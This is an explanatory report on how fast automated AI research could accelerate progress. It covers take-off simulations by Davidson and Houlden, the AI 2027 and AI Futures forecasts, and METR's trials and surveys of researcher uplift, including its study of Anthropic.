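Shorter training runs would help speed up research. If a company's methods become twice as efficient, it can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that software efficiency must double about five times to double the pace of research. Halving the length of training as well takes one more doubling, so acceleration needs about 20% more software progress.

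This estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. A simple simulation in the same note instead starts from sudden automation, with software initially doubling roughly every month. It measures the time until the modeled software becomes infinitely good.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
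|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5, with a faster start | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining doubles or triples the length of the explosion in most of these cases but never prevents it. Forethought concludes that if training runs still take about 100 days when automation arrives, an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless the company can make large improvements without retraining.

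Cutting a training run from 13 weeks to one requires a 13-fold efficiency gain, or about 2.3 years of progress at a baseline of threefold a year. A company making a year of progress per week could achieve this in less than three weeks. If it could spread the training efficiently across its chips, it could then train a new model every week, each with another year's worth of better methods. But training would occupy the chips all the time, so a company that also needed them to run experiments and AI researchers would have to make each run even shorter.

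Updating an existing model is quicker than training a new one. Forethought's March 2025 paper reports that a single improvement in fine-tuning, prompting or tools often helps on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. More efficient software for running a model can take effect at once. But a company can't easily give a finished model a new architecture, and better pretraining data has its full effect only when training starts again. The later stages of training have also been getting longer, so they may also cause delays. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these workarounds could help.

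The delay would also distort any measurement based on finished models. If a company made a year of progress every week for ten weeks and only then trained a large model, a capabilities index could show little change for several months and then a single jump.

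## Simulations and expert forecasts of take-off speed

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how much automation speeds up research at the start, whether progress then accelerates, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Nobody knows these values well, so forecasters run many simulations with different values and count how often each outcome occurs. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden used this method to model a company that automates all its AI research and gets no more chips.

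### The inputs to the simulation

"Full automation" could mean anything from slightly better AI researchers to a million superhuman ones. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable copies replace each human researcher and that each copy thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Their growth equation implies that this would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast raises it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The exponent for thinking speed is larger because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The five interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland also used imply a factor of 10, or 28 when the researchers estimated separately how much each source of speed-up, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, would contribute. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower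 median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already.

For r, the returns to software research, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2.

They estimate how far software is from its limits by comparing it with the brain. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸, so matching human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. An ideal learner could do better. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If the scaling laws for language models applied to brains, a smaller brain with far more data could perform as well using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Better-chosen data and better learning rules might add more.

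Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this distance as 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress. They admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. The historical record offers little support for gains of this size, since the largest that Epoch AI had found was about a hundredfold, for training a model like GPT-2.

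### One run, step by step

Suppose every input takes its median value. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take 11.4 days. The limits are 11 years of overall progress away. With the chips fixed, software has to supply all of that progress, which takes 22 years of software progress at recent rates, or 88 doublings. After each doubling, the simulation updates the time needed for the next one:

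- next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

The exponent on labour, 0.3, allows for duplicated work and scarce compute. At r = 1.2, the next doubling takes 3.4% less time, or 11.0 days. The simulation then lowers r by 1.2/88 and repeats the calculation, so that r reaches zero at the limits.

Doublings get shorter until r drops below 1, after about 15 doublings. By then nearly five months have passed, each doubling takes 8.6 days, and the progress multiplier has risen from 8 to almost 11, or a year of algorithmic progress every five weeks. The multiplier then falls, returning to 8 after nine months in total and reaching close to 5 by the end of the year. Over the year, software doubles about 35 times, which is almost nine years of software progress, or 4.4 years of overall progress.

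The result is very sensitive to r. The table shows the results of the same rule for three starting values of r that Davidson and Houlden use as illustrations, with the other inputs at their medians.

| r at the start | Highest progress multiplier | Overall progress after four months | Overall progress after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 | 1.6 years | 4.4 years |
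| 2.4 | about 460 | 9 years | 10 years |

At r = 2.4, the multiplier passes 52 after three months and stays above it for about a month. During that month, software makes 14 normal years of progress. At the peak, software doubles every five hours. No company could run useful experiments that quickly, let alone train a new model. The equations allow this rate because they include no compute ceiling.

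### The odds of a year per week

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. They also ran a version with a gradual start, in which AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress at first and reaches full automation after five years. That version starts with higher returns and more room for improvement because it begins before AI has used up the easier gains.

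| Overall progress | Within a year | Within four months | Within a year, gradual start | Within four months, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% | 32% | 24% |

They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so they summarize their results as about 60% and 20% within a year. Allowing for model retraining time changes each main result by at most two percentage points.

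A year of software progress every week for a year would equal 26 years of overall progress. No run of the main simulation can reach that, because the most distant limit is 16 years of overall progress away. At that pace, software would reach its limits in 12 to 32 weeks. Davidson and Houlden likewise think that 30 years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement or a new paradigm.

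The simulation is much less reassuring over shorter periods. It gives a 12% chance of ten years of overall progress in four months, which is equivalent to 20 years of software progress in about 17 weeks, or slightly more than a year per week. A brief peak at a year per week is more likely. With the other inputs at their medians, the multiplier reaches 52, which is that rate, if r starts at about 1.7. The simulation's range for r implies a one-in-three chance that r starts at least that high.

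The last figure depends on how one reads the distance to the limits. The median of 11 years cannot mean years of software progress, because even the most distant limit would then allow only eight years of overall progress, and 18% of the published runs reach ten. Under that reading, there would be room for only 44 doublings, and r would have to start at about 2.3.

### AI 2027's method: human years divided by a speed-up

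In the take-off forecast behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland define four milestones rather than starting from r. They estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, with a fixed staff and fixed hardware, and then divide by the speed-up that AI provides. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which matches a company's best programmer but works much faster and runs in many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all of AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which far surpasses the best person at every cognitive task.

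| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Years per week | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 0.1 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 0.5 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 5 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
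| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | 38 | – |

The multiplier rises between milestones, so the simulation interpolates it. If it climbs from 25 to 250 by the same percentage with each human year of work completed, an average human year of work takes (1/25 − 1/250)/ln 10 of a calendar year, or about 1/64. Nineteen human years then take 15 weeks, close to the four months between the median dates. The multiplier passes 52 about nine weeks after the superhuman AI researcher arrives. People alone would have needed six years to make the progress made in those nine weeks.

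The estimates of how long humans would take are mostly judgement. For the four-year gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered that the coder might already be a full researcher, or might need new training environments, which they thought people could build in about two years. They guessed five years if those environments needed much more compute or if the obstacle was scientific. The intervals for the later gaps are so wide that the medians are not very informative. At a multiplier of 250, the 95-year gap takes less than five months, but a gap of a million years takes 4,000 years.

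These multipliers compare AI with unaided researchers, who would find each advance harder than the last. A multiplier of 250 therefore may not mean five years of progress per week at the historical rate. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that their simulation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. In the model's first stage, AI automates coding until it could replace a company's entire coding staff. AI systems then improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until they match the best human researcher and can do all of a researcher's work. After that, they improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence. Unlike the earlier forecast, the model includes growth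 in compute and treats experiments as a separate input.

The new model's test for an explosion is whether better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution come sooner than the last. Under the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on other skills.

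With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The forecasters also found that take-off tends to be faster when automation comes early, because some of the same assumptions produce both.

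Revisions in 2026 mostly changed the forecast dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070. The August version also simulates the leading model's training run, which makes very fast take-offs less likely.

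### A speed-up without an explosion

Automation would speed up research even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain acceleration. In *Speed-up calculator*, a tool from Forethought, Davidson estimates the size of this speed-up if compute keeps growing at its usual rate. More compute lets a company run more AI researchers and train better ones, so its research workforce grows faster than a human staff could. Better software then enlarges the workforce again. When r is below 1, each round of improvement adds r times as much as the one before, so the rounds sum to 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r). The loop doubles the pace at r = 0.5 and raises it fivefold at r = 0.8.

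Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs make software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. That would meet Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the overall pace, without an explosion. For the loop alone to produce a year of progress per week (a multiplier of 52) without an explosion, r would have to be about 0.98, which is almost high enough to cause one.

### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

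A few people with similar views built all of these models. To get a wider range of opinion, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, six years of growth would be a nearly two-billion-fold increase.

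The specialists' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI first outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks hardly changed either group's forecasts, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought the speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

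If compute grows as usual, tripling overall progress corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of about 5, so even the pace that most participants thought unlikely is only about a tenth of a year of algorithmic progress per week. The sample was tiny, METR calls the results only suggestive, and some participants seem to have interpreted the question differently. Davidson and Houlden's 57% is conditional on full automation having happened, whereas the survey forecasts include the chance that it won't happen by 2029, so the two aren't directly comparable.

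Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The questions covered how AI might automate AI research, what might hold it back, how companies would use it, and what the risks were.

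Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

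Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased systems, but several participants noted that strong believers tend to join such companies and that the companies profit from high expectations. The sample may also overrepresent people who take the subject seriously, since they are more likely to accept an interview about it and ten participants came through personal recommendations or a training programme in AI safety. The counts are also less certain because one author developed the categories alone and an AI system sorted participants' positions on some questions. None of the counts measures how fast participants thought an explosion would be, so the interviews support taking the possibility seriously but do not favour any particular speed.

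### Comparing AI 2027 with events

AI 2027 contained dated predictions that could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%, and their August update gave 70–90%. An article on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate of how much AI had sped up research was only 17% of the speed-up they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, a sign of real usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

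In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

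Such an unlikely outcome counts against the model, unless METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues still used the model again, keeping only the small fraction of simulations that matched the new figure, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. When they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, which makes 2027 plausible without relying on those few simulations.

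Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thinks progress is several months ahead of AI 2027. Mowshowitz bases this on METR's twofold estimate and on Anthropic's capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters are overreacting.

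Naam had reached a different conclusion in September after comparing the AI 2027 scenario with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted into METR's task horizons. These horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Naam saw no runaway acceleration and argued that real research is much harder than both benchmarks and AI 2027 suggest.

The disagreement is partly about data. Naam wrote before METR's report, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make the faster trend clear. The two also address different questions. Progress can double in speed, and so outpace the early months of a scenario, without accelerating uncontrollably.

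AI 2027 depicts human-level AI arriving in the year its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later, which makes being ahead of the scenario more surprising. So far, the comparison covers only the period leading up to full automation. Nobody has yet observed the stage that Davidson and Houlden simulate, or the one in which AI 2027's multiplier passes 25. In the scenario's June 2027, overall progress is about five times its normal pace, which is two and a half times the pace METR estimated for Anthropic. If events stayed five months ahead of the scenario, Anthropic would reach that pace in January 2027.

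## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

Until AI systems can do research alone, their effect on the pace of progress depends largely on researcher uplift, which is how much more research value people produce with AI tools. In principle, anyone can measure uplift by having people do some of their work with AI and some without. In the best-known attempt, participants were badly wrong about their own uplift.

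### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

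Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

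METR's programmers defined each task before they knew whether they would have AI, so having AI for a task could not affect how they defined it. Earlier field experiments measured output by counting lines of code or proposed changes, and found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise such counts without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces.

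Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Economists expected a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6).

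Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted less than 44% of that output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the size of the code. These two may not apply to AI researchers, who also write a lot of short-lived code for experiments. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. The programmers' misjudgement of how AI affected their speed matters more for later evidence, much of which consists of people estimating their own uplift.

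### Why the second trial was hard to read

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The last column of the table converts the change in time into working speed.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
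| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Taken at face value, the results show that AI went from slowing the original group down to speeding it up, although both newer intervals are consistent with no effect. But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

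A trial can miss most of the speed-up from AI if programmers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand or two with AI. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the programmer 1.9 times as fast. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the trial, it will show no speed-up.

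METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task took. Others were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nonetheless concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially. People who dropped out of the trial said they expected to lose a lot of time working without AI, which supports this conclusion. The trial gives little idea of how large the speed-up is.

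As models improve, such trials will become harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI. METR could assign each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none, which would stop participants from withholding particular tasks but would make those most enthusiastic about AI even less willing to join. It is also considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and choosing the tasks itself.

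### Why speed overstates value

Surveys avoid these problems by asking people to imagine working without AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

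The gap arises because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks much faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken two days. That is a 16-fold speed-up, assuming eight-hour days, but the researcher has gained little if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. Some METR staff call this a "Cadillac task", one that a person does only because AI has made it quick.

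A case from Anthropic is harder to classify. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Few companies would have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were probably worth less than that, though perhaps still a lot.

In a note on these distinctions, METR (2026) compares three measures:

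- Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work a person would have done without AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work the person actually does with AI.
- Uplift in value is the increase in what the work is worth, after the person has changed tasks.

Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI then halves the time each piece of code takes, and the engineer still splits the day equally, producing four documents and eight pieces of code. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises from 4 to 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

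The gap between the measures grows as AI improves. The table compares this example with one in which a piece of code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Measure | Coding twice as fast | Coding five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

Amdahl's law with a fixed mix of tasks gives the uplift on the tasks researchers did before they had AI, which tends to understate AI's value. Estimating how long their current work would take without AI gives the uplift on the tasks they do now that they have it, which tends to overstate the value. The true value lies between the two if researchers divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task, but METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they know this.

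Answers about value can also be inaccurate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers but didn't. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could look up the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

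Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the programmers in the first trial held a similar belief, that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a 1.25-fold speed-up. They were actually working at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If that error still applied a year later, a reported doubling in value would be a gain of about a third. The error may well have shrunk as people gained experience and the tools improved, but nobody has repeated the comparison under conditions that would show this.

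METR still considers an average gain of this size plausible. It advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or people who study productivity instead of relying on workers' views of their own output.

### From eight times the code to a doubling of research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much code staff merged, or added to the company's shared codebase, a measure that doesn't depend on their impressions. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

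Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies in a note of July 2026, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Kwa stresses that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The simplest version treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, planning and writing:

- research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

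Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median value that people found reasonable when asked. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other work stays the same and output rises by a factor of 8^β, which is 2.83 at β = 0.5.

This version assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code. They might spend less if the other half has become the bottleneck, or more if code can take its place. Kwa therefore also uses a version with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other research work:

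- U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))
- M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is researcher uplift, g is how many times faster researchers code per hour, and M is the rise in code output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each value of σ determines both g and U.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
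| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift, U, barely changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, and only an enormous speed-up would produce eight times as much code, whereas if it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it and a modest speed-up is enough. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M, the multiple by which code output rises, is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of eight happens to be close to that. If code output rose 50-fold, the result would be about 45 times as sensitive to σ, so the same method may be of little use for later years.

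The estimated uplift is much more sensitive to β. The simple formula gives 1.9 at β = 0.3 and 4.3 at β = 0.7. An eightfold rise in code implies an uplift above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but doesn't vary it.

AI may also speed up unimportant code more than code that has to be right. When Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes a much smaller speed-up on the latter, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa then gives three plausible reasons why even this could be too high:

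- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this reduces the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.
- Researchers may write a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.
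- Researchers may spend more time coding than is good for their research, because AI has made it more fun.

Wordier code probably doesn't account for most of the growth. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa doubts that the newer models are much wordier. But moderate versions of these problems could add up. If the code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, and a third of what would remain after trimming is worthless, useful output has risen only about threefold and the uplift is 1.7.

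Kwa thinks two other possibilities are less likely. AI might greatly speed up a small share of the coding and barely speed up the rest, or Anthropic's count of active contributors might have changed in a way that inflates the average. The estimate could also be too low, because the calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. The calculation makes an uplift below 2 look less likely, but it can't rule one out without data on how useful the extra code is.

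### The dispute over a fourfold gain

In its April 2026 safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic took the estimate seriously and called it consistent with the company's own experience. It also concluded that overall progress was less than twice its normal pace, and that doubling the normal pace would require a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger.

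Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had not explained what "fourfold" meant. Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy if its staff lost all AI tools but could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. If that were true, Greenblatt would expect AI to be able to replace a company's programmers in about 1.3 years instead of four. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and estimated the real multiplier at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

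Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gave Greenblatt's estimate that AI was speeding up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The estimate was again defined as how much faster people would have to work to be equally happy without AI. Greenblatt thought the answer might be between 3 and 20 if the question were instead how much longer people's current work would take without AI. The staff's figure of 4 and Greenblatt's 1.6 could therefore describe the same situation.

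Anthropic later said that it had polled 130 people on its research teams in March and asked about their output on projects they would have worked on regardless. Anyone who followed that instruction closely should have left out most Cadillac tasks, so those tasks are less likely to explain the median of 4. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about their current tasks anyway. Anthropic now expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, partly because of METR's findings on self-reports.

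Other evidence in the Mythos assessment supports the same conclusion. In the first weeks of use, several people claimed that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. In a separate survey, only one of 18 staff thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

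Greenblatt's figures are also low-confidence guesses, and they are hard to reconcile with the code records. Code output in the first quarter of 2026 was 5.8 times its old level, which would imply an uplift of 2.4 in Kwa's simplest formula. By the same formula, an uplift of only 1.55 would require useful code output to have risen just 2.4-fold, with well over half of the new code being padding or of little value. That is possible, but only Anthropic has the evidence needed to show it.

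An earlier Anthropic survey had drawn similar criticism. In February 2026, the company published a risk report that argued, based partly on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR judged the survey to be little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR further objected that the argument left out the chance of a large speed-up before full automation.

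METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. When fewer than 20 people answer a survey, a mistake in one response can noticeably change the result.

### From individual uplift to the pace of progress

Even if we knew researcher uplift precisely, the pace of AI progress would be uncertain, because experiments also need compute. If labour and compute have equal weight and we allow for duplicated work, as in the earlier calculation, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight and attributes two thirds of normal progress to algorithms, which makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast. At a 40-fold uplift, Greenblatt's formula makes progress more than five times as fast, whereas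 Anthropic expected it to be about twice as fast. Trials of individual programmers can't settle this disagreement, which affects how soon Anthropic would expect to cross its own threshold.

Individual gains also don't simply add up across a company. Anthropic reports that people now produce code faster than colleagues can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. A trial that times one person's tasks would miss any delay this causes for others. It would also miss later benefits, such as a better choice of experiments that saves a month of computing time.

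Randomized trials can show that AI caused a change in speed, but METR's participants were open-source programmers using public models, not researchers training a frontier model. Surveys can cover unreleased models and work inside AI companies, but nobody can check the answers against a version of the company without AI. Records of output don't rely on people's impressions, but it is hard to decide what the output is worth. METR has also analysed 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with a coding agent, listed in METR's *Notes*, to find an upper bound on uplift. Such transcripts show only the tasks that people chose to give to AI, where the savings are likely to be largest.

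All these measures also become less useful as AI approaches full automation, because comparing a person who has AI with the same person without it means little once AI does work that no person could finish. Showing whether progress is accelerating also requires repeated measurements of uplift. Respondents to METR's survey put the value of AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027, which is slower growth than the year before. By October 2026, staff polls at Anthropic gave a figure of about 12, though from a different group of people and without any independent check.

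## METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company's models are improving requires comparing the models themselves, including unreleased ones, because staff polls and counts of code can't show it. METR made such a comparison at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. METR published the full account, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

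### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with key employees, within an agreed scope that left out the most sensitive topics. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included:

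- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had produced which advances
- staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents

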